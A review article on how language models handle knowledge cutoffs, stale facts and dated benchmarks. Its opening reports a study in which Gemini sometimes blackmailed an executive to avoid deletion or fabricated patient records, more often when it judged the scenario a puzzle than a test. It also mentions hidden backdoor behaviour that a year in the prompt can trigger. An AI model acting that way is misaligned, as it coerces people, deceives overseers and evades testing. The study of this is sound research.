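A model that treats real events as invented may also treat its own actions as having no consequences. Google DeepMind studied this in 2026 using invented scenarios. In one, Gemini had to complete a clinic's patient records before an audit, although some of the data did not exist. In another, Gemini could avoid deletion only by blackmailing an executive. A second model read Gemini's full reasoning and recorded whether Gemini treated the situation as artificial and, if so, what Gemini took it to be.

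Gemini acted unethically less often than it did overall when its reasoning described the scenario as a trap or a safety test, and more often when its reasoning described a puzzle or a simulation. In some cases, it reasoned that blackmail was the intended solution to a puzzle. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 reliably refused to act unethically in the same scenarios, so the pattern does not hold for every model.

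Google DeepMind notes that this is an association and does not prove that the model's interpretation caused its behaviour. Gemini might also talk more about puzzles in runs where it was already heading for the forbidden action. The scenarios did not involve mistaken dates, either. The worry about dates therefore combines two separate findings, that a date after the cutoff can lead a model to treat its situation as invented, and that treating a situation as invented sometimes goes with worse conduct. No experiment described here tested both steps together, and the reported date incidents led to nothing worse than wasted time and made-up links.

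In the study, Gemini was right that the patients did not exist. But an agent, a model that can take actions by itself, might wrongly conclude that real patient records dated 2026 belonged to a simulation, and fill in missing values because it believed no patient would be affected.

Date errors also complicate safety testing. If a test contains dates well after a model's cutoff, the model may treat the scenario as artificial for that reason alone and behave better or worse than it otherwise would. Its developer could then draw the wrong conclusion about its behaviour with real users. Van Adrichem and colleagues also point to earlier experiments in which changing the current year could set off harmful behaviour hidden in a model. A sentence in the prompt easily changes the year a model states, so an attacker able to add one could set off such behaviour.

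### What a date in the system prompt fixes

Developers usually deal with the problem by telling the model the date. Google's *Prompt design strategies* recommends adding two sentences to the system prompt for Gemini 3 Flash, one reminding the model that it is 2026 and another stating that its knowledge cutoff is January 2025. The first is meant to make the model use the right year in its search queries. Otherwise, a search for the latest version of a product might include "2024" and return old pages.

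A model that knows both the current date and its cutoff can calculate how old its knowledge is and expect unfamiliar news. The current date alone doesn't show how much it has missed. Willison (2026) reports in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* that the prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's apps gives the end of June 2026 as the cutoff and inserts the current date. It then tells the model to answer as a well-informed person from June 2026 would if talking to somebody from the current date.

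A prompt of this kind does not supply the missing news. The April 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 4.7, in Anthropic's *System Prompts* (2026), therefore tells the model neither to agree with nor to deny claims about events after its cutoff when it cannot search. Instead, the model should say that its information may be out of date and suggest turning on web search. Following this instruction keeps the model from accusing a user of faking the news, but also from confirming news that is true.

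Anthropic has written a few important pieces of news into its models' prompts. Willison reports that the prompt for Claude 4.6 stated that Donald Trump was president and had taken office in January 2025, because the model would otherwise deny it. Anthropic removed the statement for version 4.7, which had a later cutoff. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), dated 9 November, contains a longer notice about the company's own products. It states that Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 12 June to comply with American export controls, and restored it on 1 July. Both events came after Opus 5's cutoff, so the notice adds that this text is the model's only source of information about them and that the model should not deny them. This method works for a handful of facts that a developer can foresee, but no developer can list everything that has changed.

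The prompt also does not reach every user. Anthropic gives Claude the current date in its apps, but updates to those prompts do not apply to the API, which other companies' software uses to access the model. Users in the Gemini 2.5 thread likewise reported that the Gemini app gave the right date, while the same model in AI Studio, a workspace for programmers where tools are off by default, answered 2024. A programmer who builds a product on such a model has to supply the date and keep it current, because a fixed statement like Google's recommended sentence about 2026 will be out of date on 1 January 2027.

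## Why a model gives an old answer when it has seen the new one

Models sometimes give an outdated answer even when they have also learned the newer fact. Van Adrichem and colleagues got mostly outdated answers from base models, but those answers don't show whether the models had never learned the newer name or had learned it and still gave the older one. The difference matters because a missing fact has to come from outside the model, while a better question may be enough to elicit one it has already learned.

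### How the older answer wins

Suppose Anna Berg ran a national railway from 2012 to 2021, Carl Lund took over in January 2022, and a model's training text ends in December 2023. Each year, 90 sentences name the head of the railway without a date, and ten name the head and give the year. Two of the sentences dated after the handover still name Berg, because someone republished an old page under a new date. These invented figures give the following totals.

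| Sentences in the training text | Naming Berg | Naming Lund |
|---|---|---|
| Undated | 900 | 180 |
| Dated 2012 to 2021 | 100 | 0 |
| Dated 2022 or 2023 | 2 | 18 |

Suppose a model reproduces the proportions in its training text. The prompt "The head of the railway is" resembles the undated sentences, so the model gives Berg a probability of 900/1,080, or 83%. "In 2023, the head of the railway is" resembles the sentences from 2022 and 2023, so it gives Lund 18/20, or 90%. The same weights produce both answers. Lund would need ten years in the job to become as probable as Berg on the undated prompt, and longer if many old copies of pages about Berg remained on the web.

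Real models are more complicated than this, but frequency does affect what they recall. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that a model was more likely to recall a fact the more often that fact appeared in the pretraining text. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) found that models did better on historical trivia than on questions about recent decades, possibly because encyclopedias and educational pages repeat older facts more often.

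Models often pick the correct answer when their training text contradicts itself. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) suggests that the truth is easier for a model to learn than unpredictable errors, but not easier than a coherent set of false statements. Outdated text is coherent, since the pages that name Berg agree with one another and were right when written.

A model can learn to use the year to choose between answers, provided its training makes the year useful. Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *Specialists Learn Faster*, trained small models on biographies of 25,000 invented people whose jobs and employers changed between 2000 and 2024. They express the value of knowing the year as

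benefit of the year = lowest possible loss without the year − lowest possible loss with it,

where the loss is the prediction error that training reduces. When the records came in date order, neighbouring records of a person usually gave the same employer, so the benefit was close to zero. The resulting models did well on whichever period they had seen last and poorly on the others. When the records were in random order, different employers for the same person appeared close together and the model needed the year to tell them apart. Those models answered well for every period. Undated sentences offer no such help, however they are ordered.

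### How often the newer answer is there but loses

*Set the Clock* (Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues, 2024) provided early evidence that a model can give an older answer even when its weights contain a newer one. The researchers built 20,148 questions from Wikipedia tables, each with at least five different answers between 2000 and 2023. Llama 2's training text ran to September 2022, but its answers best matched those for 2019. The researchers fine-tuned it on the 2022 answers to questions it could already sometimes answer correctly. The test questions came from other Wikipedia pages and did not mention a year, yet the model's score on the 2022 answers rose by up to 62%. Since the fine-tuning had not supplied those answers, at least some of them must have been in the weights already. Fine-tuning on answers from 2010 raised its score for that year to 2.8 times the original.

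*ChroKnowledge* (Park and colleagues, 2025) extended this kind of testing beyond Wikipedia. According to *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026), the *ChroKnowledge* test set has 37,606 items about things that change, including medical terms and US federal regulations, and 27,373 about things that do not, such as mathematical facts. The stable items help separate trouble with time from a general lack of knowledge. But because every question names a year, the test cannot show how a model answers when the question doesn't name one.

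Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, compared dated and undated questions. They collected 8,746 handovers from 2010 to 2024 involving heads of state, heads of government, chief executives, chairpersons and head coaches. For each, they measured the probability that four small open base models gave to the old and new names, averaged over tokens so that long names were not at a disadvantage. They define parametric temporal conflict as a case where the older name scores higher after a plain question ("Who is the …?") but the newer one scores higher after a question that begins with "As of" and a date. "Parametric" refers to the model's parameters, or weights.

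The older name scored higher on the plain question in 53–54% of all handovers. A model that recognised neither name would also prefer the older one about half the time, so the researchers kept only the handovers where the newer name had an average probability of at least about 5% per token on the dated question. The table gives the share of these that were conflicts, and how often three changes then put the newer name ahead.

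| Model | Conflicts | Date prefix | Request for the latest fact | Random nudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 4.1% | 61% | 42% | 26% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.1% | 78% | 28% | 18% |
| Mistral 7B | 8.5% | 79% | 15% | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.3% | 81% | 19% | 31% |

The date prefix was a short opening such as "In 2023:". It worked in 61–81% of cases, but the researchers had selected those cases because another dated wording worked on them, so the prefix would probably help less with outdated answers in general. Asking for the "most up-to-date fact" did much worse, perhaps because the model then has to work out which answer is the latest.

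As a control, the researchers nudged the model's internal numbers in a random direction. This reversed 18–31% of the conflicts, so in many of them the two names must have been almost equally likely. For Mistral and Llama, the random nudge reversed more conflicts than asking for the latest fact did. A nudge of the same size in the direction that a date usually produces reversed 29–62%, which suggests that the preference for the older name comes partly from missing time information.

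These rates do not measure how often users get stale answers, because the researchers chose facts that they knew had changed and compared only two names. When the base models wrote freely, they often gave a definition or no name, and no method reliably produced the newer name.

Phan and Nguyen tested 67 models that people actually use. They asked about Vietnam's merger of its 63 provinces into 34 on 1 July 2025, which changed thousands of facts at once. The former province of Bình Dương, for example, is now part of Ho Chi Minh City. At least 20 of the models knew about the reform, but when asked a plain question about an old address, 14 of those 20 named the new province alone in at most 11% of their answers. Adding a date to the question raised this to as much as 100%. An address in the old format may steer a model towards old text, so the effect could be smaller for other questions.

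For most models, a date in the question also worked better than the same date in the system prompt. In a smaller follow-up with 80 addresses, the researchers put today's date in the system prompt and switched off the models' reasoning. Ten of twelve models still gave only the old province in 68–100% of their answers. With reasoning on and an "as of" date in the question, seven of eight never gave only the old province. The date that developers put in the system prompt may therefore not be enough to bring out the newer fact.

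### Keeping later knowledge out

Models also have trouble leaving out newer facts. A historian may want an answer as of 1950, and an investor may want to know whether a model would have predicted last year's prices without having read about them. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* points out that training text includes accounts written after an event, so a model learns the outcome together with the news that came before it.

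In *ExAnte*, presented at the computational linguistics conference EACL, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked three models for the exact dates of disasters, elections and other events. They told the models to assume that the current date was a week, a month or a year before each event. They counted only events that a model could date correctly without this instruction, so every correct date it gave with the instruction revealed knowledge from after the assumed date.

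When the assumed date was one week before the event, GPT-4o gave the true date 67% of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 60% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 97%. When it was one year before, the rates were 12%, 28% and 86%. Explicitly telling the models not to use later information cut the one-week rates to 38% for GPT-4o and 27% for Claude, but Gemini's was 98%. Asking the models to check their own answers lowered the rates to 34%, 3% and 20%.

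These questions were unusually hard to refuse because each one described the event as if it had already happened. A model may have answered to be helpful, even if it could tell that the event came after the assumed date. The study's share-price test avoids this problem. When GPT-4o was asked to forecast prices a year ahead, its forecasts for prices it had memorised came within 3% of the real price 87% of the time. Telling it to ignore later information reduced this to 7%, so it had largely stopped giving the memorised prices, but it did not produce sensible forecasts instead. The average gap between its forecasts and those of human analysts grew from $72 to $491.

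Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, looked for prompts that make a model answer as if its cutoff were earlier. Their hardest questions depend on an event after that cutoff without mentioning it. Such a question might ask, as of 2019, how busy airports will be in 2020. GPT-4o answered 51% of these questions correctly with a plain cutoff instruction, but only 25% when told to think step by step. The researchers suspect that longer reasoning brings up related facts from after the cutoff. The score rose to 66% when the model was told to restate the cutoff and then briefly recall relevant facts with their years.

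They also asked Llama 3.3 70B whether each of 900 historical events had ever occurred, with an assumed cutoff in the year of the event or up to nine years earlier. The correct answer was always no. The plain instruction worked 72% of the time, and the two recall steps raised this to 90%. Step-by-step reasoning also helped here, raising it to 82%, so its effect depends on the question. The plain instruction was least reliable when the cutoff fell in the year of the event, which is consistent with the higher leakage over short gaps in *ExAnte*.

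Most of these models date from 2024. *Chronologic* (2026) tested newer models on a related skill, representing the past in the language of the time, which is more a test of style than of leaked facts. Kimi K3 missed the target date by an average of 6.6 years, compared with 12.6 for a model trained only on older text, but it scored lower on a measure of human authenticity.

The surest way to keep later knowledge out of a model is to train it only on earlier text. *DatedGPT* measured the effect on an investment strategy based on news headlines. When models trained only on text up to the previous year scored the headlines, the strategy earned an average return of 28.3 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). When the model trained on text up to 2024 scored every year's headlines, the strategy earned 33.0, so later knowledge made it look about a sixth more profitable.

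### Whether models store dates with facts

Adding a year to a question can change a model's answer, so the weights must link at least some facts to years. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2026) studies how this works in four open models. Its example is the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo, who played for Real Madrid in 2010 and Juventus in 2020. The study used only facts for which a model could give different, correct answers for at least two different years.

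The researchers blocked attention, the mechanism that carries information between tokens, from the year to other parts of the prompt. They found that the year affects the answer by two routes. In the early and middle layers of the model, it alters the internal representation of the name "Ronaldo". In later layers, it acts directly at the point where the model predicts the next word. For most questions, the year affected the answer by both routes.

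Copying the representation of the subject's name from a prompt about one year into a prompt about another made the first year's answer more likely and the second year's answer less likely, while other answers hardly changed. A general signal for the year, estimated from other subjects, had at most about a quarter of this effect. The model had therefore learned links between a particular subject, a year and an answer, not just a general idea of what 2010 was like.

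These links work only when something in the prompt supplies a year, and they don't indicate when an answer stops being true. *Fresh in memory* (2025) found that a model's internal numbers also reflect when during training it learned something. But a page from 2015 can turn up late in training, so this timing is a poor guide to when a fact was true.

Building a clock into a model has not worked well so far. In *Engram Injection*, Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026) stored changing facts in small sets of extra weights attached to a model and supplied the current time as a separate input. They asked 62 pairs of questions, one before and one after each fact changed. Their method got no pair entirely right, while the same model got 59 pairs right with the full dated history in its prompt. The model could use dates in its prompt but not those the researchers had tried to build into its weights,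 though one small experiment does not rule out a better design.

### Whether a model can flag its own stale answers

Without a stored expiry date, a model would need some other sign that an answer is out of date. In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) looked for such a sign in six models with 2 to 9 billion weights and cutoffs between September 2022 and June 2024. They wrote 3,511 queries about heads of government, head coaches, chairpersons and owners, then sorted the answers by whether the fact had changed since the model's cutoff and whom the model named. The examples are from Llama 2.

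| Category | Changed since cutoff? | Model's answer | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable-correct | No | The right holder | Carney at the Bank of England in 2014 |
| Anachronism | No | A holder who left before the cutoff | Toshiba as owner of Dynabook in 2020 (it was Sharp) |
| Stale recall | Yes | A holder who left before the cutoff | Tuchel as coach of PSG in 2026 (it was Luis Enrique) |
| Obsolete-current | Yes | The holder at the cutoff | Wolf as governor of Pennsylvania in 2024 (it was Shapiro) |
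| Confabulation | Yes | Nobody on record | Bilić as coach of NK Lokomotiva in 2026 (it was Jelavić) |

Without new information, a model can avoid an obsolete-current answer only by declining to answer. In stale recall, the model names someone who had already left the post when its training text ended. Across the six models, more than half of the outdated answers about changed facts (454 of 850) were stale recall. Some of the newer names may have been too rare in the training text for the models to learn.

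The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal numbers as it begins its answer, to predict whether the fact had changed since the cutoff. On facts left out of the probe's training, it scored a randomly chosen changed fact above an unchanged one 80–93% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Methods based on the model's confidence, consistency or apparent correctness averaged 49–56%. A model can be very sure of a stale answer, and confidence was higher for 31% of the stale answers than for the typical correct answer.

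The probe also gave stale recalls higher scores than correct answers in every model. A second probe scored 0.89–0.99 at separating stale recalls from invented names. The models' internal numbers therefore differ between stale, correct and invented answers, even when the answers sound equally sure.

A model's internal numbers can indicate a change that happened after its training ended, partly because some posts change hands more often than others. A formula that used only how often a post had changed hands before the cutoff scored 0.71 on facts where the probe scored 0.91, so the probe must also pick up something else. But the researchers had trained the probe on records of later changes, which the model never had. The probe's success shows that the internal numbers contain useful clues, but it doesn't show that the model recognises its answer as stale.

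Finding a newer answer that the model has learned but not given is harder. Hossain and colleagues trained a probe to detect the conflicts they studied from the undated question, and it scored only 0.47–0.66. The two probes were trained to detect different things in different models, so the results do not contradict each other. But a model that cannot reliably detect these conflicts cannot be relied on to warn users about them, and users cannot rely on how confident it sounds instead.

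A developer with access to the model's internal numbers could still use them to decide which answers to check. In a simulation by Elbadry and colleagues, checking the 20% of queries with the highest probe scores caught 63% of the stale facts. Checking the same share, chosen by how often the post had changed hands, caught 49%, and this method requires only a list of past office holders.

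## How much accuracy falls as the world moves on

Until about 2021, researchers mostly tested language models on text from the same years as the training text, so the tests could not show whether models did worse on later text. In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) trained two versions of a model on equal amounts of text, one ending in September 2017 and the other including 2018 and 2019, and tested both on unseen articles from those two years. The older version's perplexity was 6% higher on one collection of news, 8% higher on scientific abstracts and 16% higher on a larger news collection, and the difference grew over the two years. Later researchers also compared periods, but most now test whether a model gives the right answer, using changed facts, news forecasts and professional tasks.

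### Predicting new text

Measuring perplexity requires no questions or answer key, so a researcher can do it on any amount of new text and see which words the model predicts poorly. Lazaridou and colleagues picked out 287 words that were new or had become much more common since 2017, such as "Novichok", the name of a nerve agent. The older model's perplexity was 110 on these words, compared with 22 on all words. It was 695 the first time such a word appeared in an article but only 76 the second time, provided that the first was still in the text the model could see, so a model can use a new word almost immediately once its input contains it.

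Perplexity can also change for reasons unrelated to facts. *Is Your LLM Outdated?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced FreshBench, which tests models on new text and on forecasts. The text part uses bits per character, a measure related to perplexity that divides by characters instead of tokens, so that models that split text into tokens differently can be compared. The models did steadily worse on newer BBC news but about equally well on newer Wikipedia pages. In a sample, GPT-4o classified 92% of the BBC text as recent and 98% of the Wikipedia text as historical. A new Wikipedia page, such as one called "History of India", can contain only old information.

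The models' predictions on scientific papers suddenly improved around March 2024. Zhu and colleagues suspect that scientists had begun to write more like chatbots, which would have made their papers easier to predict without the models knowing any more science.

### Questions whose answers changed

Asking about facts is a more direct test, but the result depends heavily on which facts the researcher picks. Elbadry and colleagues count a fact as drifted if the answer on record at a model's cutoff differs from the current one, whether or not the model learned the earlier answer. A test made only of drifted facts shows how a model handles change, but it exaggerates how often an ordinary user would get a wrong answer.

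Some tests include facts from a subject's whole history. In *EvolveBench*, Zhu, Liao and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models questions such as who ran Apple on 1 January 1998. GPT-4o did best, with 72% correct when the question gave a single date and 76% when it gave the whole period in office. The models averaged about 80% for heads of state, 56% for companies, 43% for athletes and 26% for other organisations. EvolveBench also has questions about 2050, to which the right answer is "Unknown". GPT-4o gave that answer 99% of the time and Llama 3 8B 2% of the time.

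These scores measure how much a model learned about different periods, not how much accuracy it has lost. A model that cannot name who led an organisation in 2005 probably never learned the name, and its failure is not a sign of outdated knowledge.

Testing models on Vietnam's administrative reform of 1 July 2025 avoids much of this difficulty, because thousands of facts changed on one day and official tables give the new answers. The reform merged provinces, abolished all 696 districts and replaced 10,035 wards and communes with 3,321. Phan and Nguyen wrote 7,995 questions about it, including some about places where nothing had changed. They sorted the questions about wards by whether the province had changed and whether the ward had changed, to distinguish outdated answers from ignorance of Vietnamese geography.

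Seven small models that had not learned of the reform answered 73–91% of questions correctly for places where neither of two details had changed, and 0–1% where both had. In the second group, they gave the pre-reform answer 88–95% of the time. The first group was easier because the correct answer often repeated a name from the question. The models averaged 32–35% over the whole test, but this average is hard to interpret by itself because it would have been much higher if the test had included more unchanged places.

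The models were more accurate on the reform's main changes than on its details. GPT-6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 could name the successor of every province that had been absorbed into another. But when asked for a ward's new name in questions that mentioned the reform, their accuracy was only 40%, 65% and 46%, respectively. Four weaker models gave the correct new province for 68–84% of the affected wards, but the correct new ward for at most 4%. All of these models would have appeared up to date on a test that covered only the main changes.

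Because the test included places that had not changed, it also caught the opposite error. When the question gave a recent date or mentioned the reform, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 placed some unaffected wards in neighbouring provinces, and their accuracy on unaffected wards fell by 18–21 percentage points.

### Predicting the news

Forecasting tests use questions that have no known answer when written. The second part of FreshBench takes such questions from Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. One is about the range President Biden's approval rating will fall in on 7 June 2024. A model released after that date may have been trained on text that includes the result, while an older model has to predict it.

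The November 2023 version of GPT-4 answered 66% of the questions correctly for the period before its release. In the five two-month periods after it, the score was between 36% and 47%, with no steady trend. Llama 2 7B started at 27% and then ranged from 18% to 33%. Zhu and colleagues conclude that stronger models decline faster, but GPT-4's score had more room to fall because the model had probably learned more of the earlier outcomes. Most of the drop is the difference between remembering an event and predicting it, and GPT-4 still forecast better than Llama after the drop.

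FreshBench treats a model's release date as its cutoff. This guarantees that later outcomes were not in the training text, but it also counts the time between the end of the training data and the release as a period the model should know. Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024), in *Are LLMs Prescient?*, also criticise FreshBench for having only 2,769 questions, spread unevenly over time. Their own test, Daily Oracle, adds questions every day. Language models read six news articles, write yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions whose answers first became known that day, and filter out unsuitable ones.

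The published results cover 31,510 questions from January 2020 to December 2024. Over that period, the models' average accuracy fell from 64.7% to 50.7% on yes-or-no questions, where guessing gives 50%, and from 58.3% to 51.7% on multiple-choice questions, where guessing gives 25%. The table shows the multiple-choice results for five of the eight models.

| Model | Cutoff | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
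|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | 76.9% | 77.7% | 74.3% | 69.4% | 61.8% |
| GPT-4 | April 2023 | 70.6% | 70.6% | 66.8% | 56.4% | 51.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | March 2023 | 52.4% | 54.2% | 50.7% | 47.9% | 47.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | September 2021 | 50.3% | 50.4% | 44.4% | 41.5% | 43.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | July 2024 | 47.9% | 50.7% | 46.8% | 45.2% | 43.3% |

GPT-4's score fell by ten points between 2022 and 2023, the year of its cutoff. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell by five points over the same period, even though its training text covered all of 2023. Roughly half of GPT-4's drop may therefore have another cause, such as harder questions or less text about recent events. All the models' scores also began to fall faster around September 2021, even those of models with cutoffs years later. Dai and colleagues suggest that older periods are overrepresented in training text and that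 more websites have blocked crawlers since ChatGPT appeared.

They also gave the models the article that contained the answer. Accuracy then approached 90%, so the questions were answerable, but most models were still less accurate on questions from later years. Dai and colleagues take this as a sign that the models' knowledge of language was out of date. It could also mean that the later questions were harder, even with the article.

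How fast accuracy falls also depends on the form of the question. After its cutoff, GPT-4 lost an average of 18.5% of its multiple-choice accuracy per year, but only 2% of its yes-or-no accuracy. Some models refused to predict the future, and the test counts a refusal as a wrong answer. For this reason, Mixtral 8x7B scored worse than guessing on the yes-or-no questions.

### Medical and legal advice

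Tests of professional knowledge use changes that could affect somebody's treatment, rights or work. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), for example, tests models on German statutes that changed after the models' cutoffs. It includes only amendments that alter something of substance, such as a right, a deadline or an amount, and not just the wording.

*Do Knowledge Cutoffs Drive Clinical Accuracy?*, a study from the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, tried to isolate the effect of the cutoff in medicine. The researchers wrote 363 multiple-choice questions from the differences between the August 2021 and June 2023 versions of the Infectious Diseases Society of America's COVID-19 treatment guideline, and gave every model the same prompts. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 13B, with cutoffs before June 2023, did much worse than the models with later cutoffs. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B all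 scored over 90%.

The study concludes that newer training data, rather than size alone, explains the improvement. The similar scores of GPT-4o and GPT-5 fit this view, although there is little room for improvement above 90%. But the models with later cutoffs were also much more capable than GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 13B. All the questions were about advice that had changed. Questions about unchanged advice would have shown how much of the older models' lag was due to something other than older training data.

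*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) covers many more subjects and years. The researchers traced successive versions of medical guidelines and used a language model to write 721 questions about advice that had changed. Each question offers the current advice, the outdated advice, two plausible alternatives and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current advice 71% of the time and the outdated advice 15% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B chose the current advice 55% of the time and the outdated advice 25% of the time.

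GPT-4o chose the current advice 45% of the time, compared with 54% for a Llama model with 3 billion weights. But GPT-4o answered "I don't know" to 37% of the questions, while the Llama model chose the outdated advice for 27%. A ranking by accuracy alone does not distinguish between answering "I don't know" and choosing advice that doctors should no longer follow.

Accuracy declined roughly linearly as the guidelines got newer, with no sharp drop at the cutoffs. Guan and colleagues suggest that newer guidelines appear less often in training text because fewer people have cited them yet. They also asked the models what earlier versions had recommended, naming the year. The models' accuracy on these questions was only 25–54% of their accuracy on current advice, so they were not simply biased toward older information. The newer advice may have sounded more plausible among the options, which would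 also help explain how such small models scored more than half.

### Programming libraries

Software offers an unusually exact record of change. Each new version of a library, a collection of ready-made functions, may add or remove functions or change the arguments they accept. In *LibEvoBench*, Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026) tested models on 29 versions of three popular Python libraries, PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. The models had to complete a function call in real code, identify a function from a description, and recall a function's arguments in a particular version.

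Some functions stayed the same in every version, while others were added, removed or changed. The unchanged functions serve as a control because they come from the same releases and appeared in the same kinds of prompt. The table gives average scores for the best model in each family and for GPT-5.5.

| Model | Unchanged functions | Changed functions | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.0% | 86.4% | 5.6 |
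| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 86.1% | 6.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 82.4% | 6.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8% | 78.5% | 9.3 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 80.2% | 68.9% | 11.3 |

The gap is larger than these averages for recent releases. For GPT-5.1, it grew from 7.5 points on the oldest PyTorch version to 24.8 on the newest, and from 5.2 to 21.7 with reasoning switched on. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, it grew from 5.6 to 11.5 without reasoning and from 4.7 to 10.9 with it. Reasoning improved the scores but did not supply the missing details.

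Telling the models which version the code used barely helped when reasoning was off, but describing the function improved accuracy by 10–20 points. When a model picked the wrong function, it usually chose another one that existed in the right version or invented one, and seldom picked one from another version. When it had to list a function's arguments from memory, generally 6–14% of those it gave belonged to another version.

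A familiar but unsuitable function is hard to catch because the code may still run, and such a function gives the model no reason to look anything up. Cipollone and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a web-search tool for 16,444 PyTorch tasks, each of which stated the library version, and the model never searched.

### Sudden loss and gradual decline

Some of these tests show a sharp drop at the cutoff and others a slow decline. The two medical studies seem to disagree because their designs differ. Comparing two versions of one guideline can show only whether a model has learned the newer one. Guan and colleagues used guidelines from 2008 to 2026 on many subjects, some well known and some obscure, so they could see a gradual loss of coverage.

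Questions about particular events can show sharper drops. Pęzik and colleagues found that scores on dated news shifted abruptly, although many models had two such shifts, often a year or more apart. *TiEBe* (2025), a test of knowledge about notable events around the world, found fairly steady accuracy for 2015–2022 and a marked drop for 2023–2025, in line with the models' cutoffs. But the 2023–2025 period combines months before and after those cutoffs, so the results cannot show how abrupt the drop was.

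The programming test shows both effects. Among models whose cutoff fell between the first and last library release, accuracy on changed functions dropped by 4.8 points over the releases before the cutoff and by a further 8.3 points after it. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had cutoffs later than every release in the test, but they also did worse on changed functions in newer versions. Cipollone and colleagues attribute the decline to people having written less code with the newer versions by the time of training. A model has therefore seen few examples of code that uses a release from shortly before its cutoff.

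How accuracy falls after the cutoff depends on the type of question. A model has learned almost nothing about new events, so its accuracy on them falls to the level of guessing or forecasting and can't drop much further. Accuracy on questions about the current state of the world declines more gradually, because nearly all of the model's answers are as good the day after the cutoff as they were before, and they go out of date only as individual facts change.

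### Separating age from quality

Newer models usually have both more recent knowledge and greater ability, so comparing an old model with a new one cannot show which made the difference. The cleanest comparison is between otherwise identical models trained on text from different periods. Lazaridou and colleagues did this in 2021 and found that a model trained on newer text could outperform one 60% larger trained on older text. *DatedGPT* extended this approach to twelve cutoffs. Training a large commercial model twelve times would cost far too much, so the best evidence of this kind comes from small models.

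Another way is to vary ability while keeping the training text the same. Cipollone and colleagues did this with three sizes of Qwen 3.5 (35, 122 and 397 billion weights). The largest scored 68.9% on changed functions and the smallest 54.7%, but all three lost about the same amount of accuracy from older to newer versions. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 had gaps about half as wide as those of earlier GPT models, but the newer models differed from the earlier ones in both ability and training data, so either or both could explain the narrower gaps.

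A researcher with access only to finished commercial models can include questions that time should not affect. If accuracy falls on those too, at least part of the drop has another cause. *FinCutBench* used old models for a similar purpose, and their nearly steady scores showed that harder questions could explain little of GPT-6 Astra's drop in accuracy.

Puzzles show why such checks are needed. The answer to a puzzle does not go out of date, yet all nine models in *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) did worse on puzzles posted after their cutoff than on those from 2020 or earlier. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 67% to 61%, and Grok 4.7 from 57% to 32%. The models may have seen the older puzzles and their solutions in training, or the newer puzzles may be harder. The study could not tell these explanations apart. It also had only 56 puzzles from after the cutoff, so only three of the nine drops were clearly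 larger than chance would produce.

### When the answer key is out of date

Tests have a knowledge age too. One popular set of questions, released in 2023, gives China as the country with the most people, so a model that correctly answers India gets no credit. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, looked for such errors in five widely used tests of factual knowledge. They selected the questions whose answers can change, searched the web for the answers as of July 2025, and compared these with the answer keys and with the replies of eight models. They defined three measures:

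- Dataset Drift Score = the share of these questions for which the key differs from the current answer.
- Evaluation Misleading Rate = the share for which a model gives the current answer and the key marks it wrong.
- Temporal Alignment Gap = the share of a model's answers that match the current facts − the share that match the key.

Suppose a test has 100 such questions and the answer key is out of date for 30 of them. If a model gives the current answer to 12 of those 30, the drift score is 30% and the misleading rate is 12%. If it also gives the old answer to 10 of the 30 and gets 50 of the other 70 right, 62 of its answers match the facts and 60 match the key. The alignment gap is then two points.

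| Test | Released | Drift score | Misleading rate across eight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 37.1% | 9.2–19.9% |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 63.8% | 7.6–17.1% |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 24.2% | 9.5–24.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 36.9% | 8.1–23.1% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 28.3% | 10.5–22.5% |

The alignment gap was positive in 70% of cases, so the models usually agreed more with the current facts than with the answer key. Each BoolQ question comes with a passage, which can also be outdated. The gap for Qwen 2.5 7B fell from +2.7 points without the passage to −12.2 with it, because the passage steered the model towards the old answer.

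The percentages apply only to the questions in each test whose answers can change, and some of them look too high. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions, so random answers would disagree with its key about half the time, yet its drift score is 64%. Some of the disagreement probably comes from the automated search. When people checked a sample of 105 answers, they found that about 10% did not correctly reflect the web pages the search had found.

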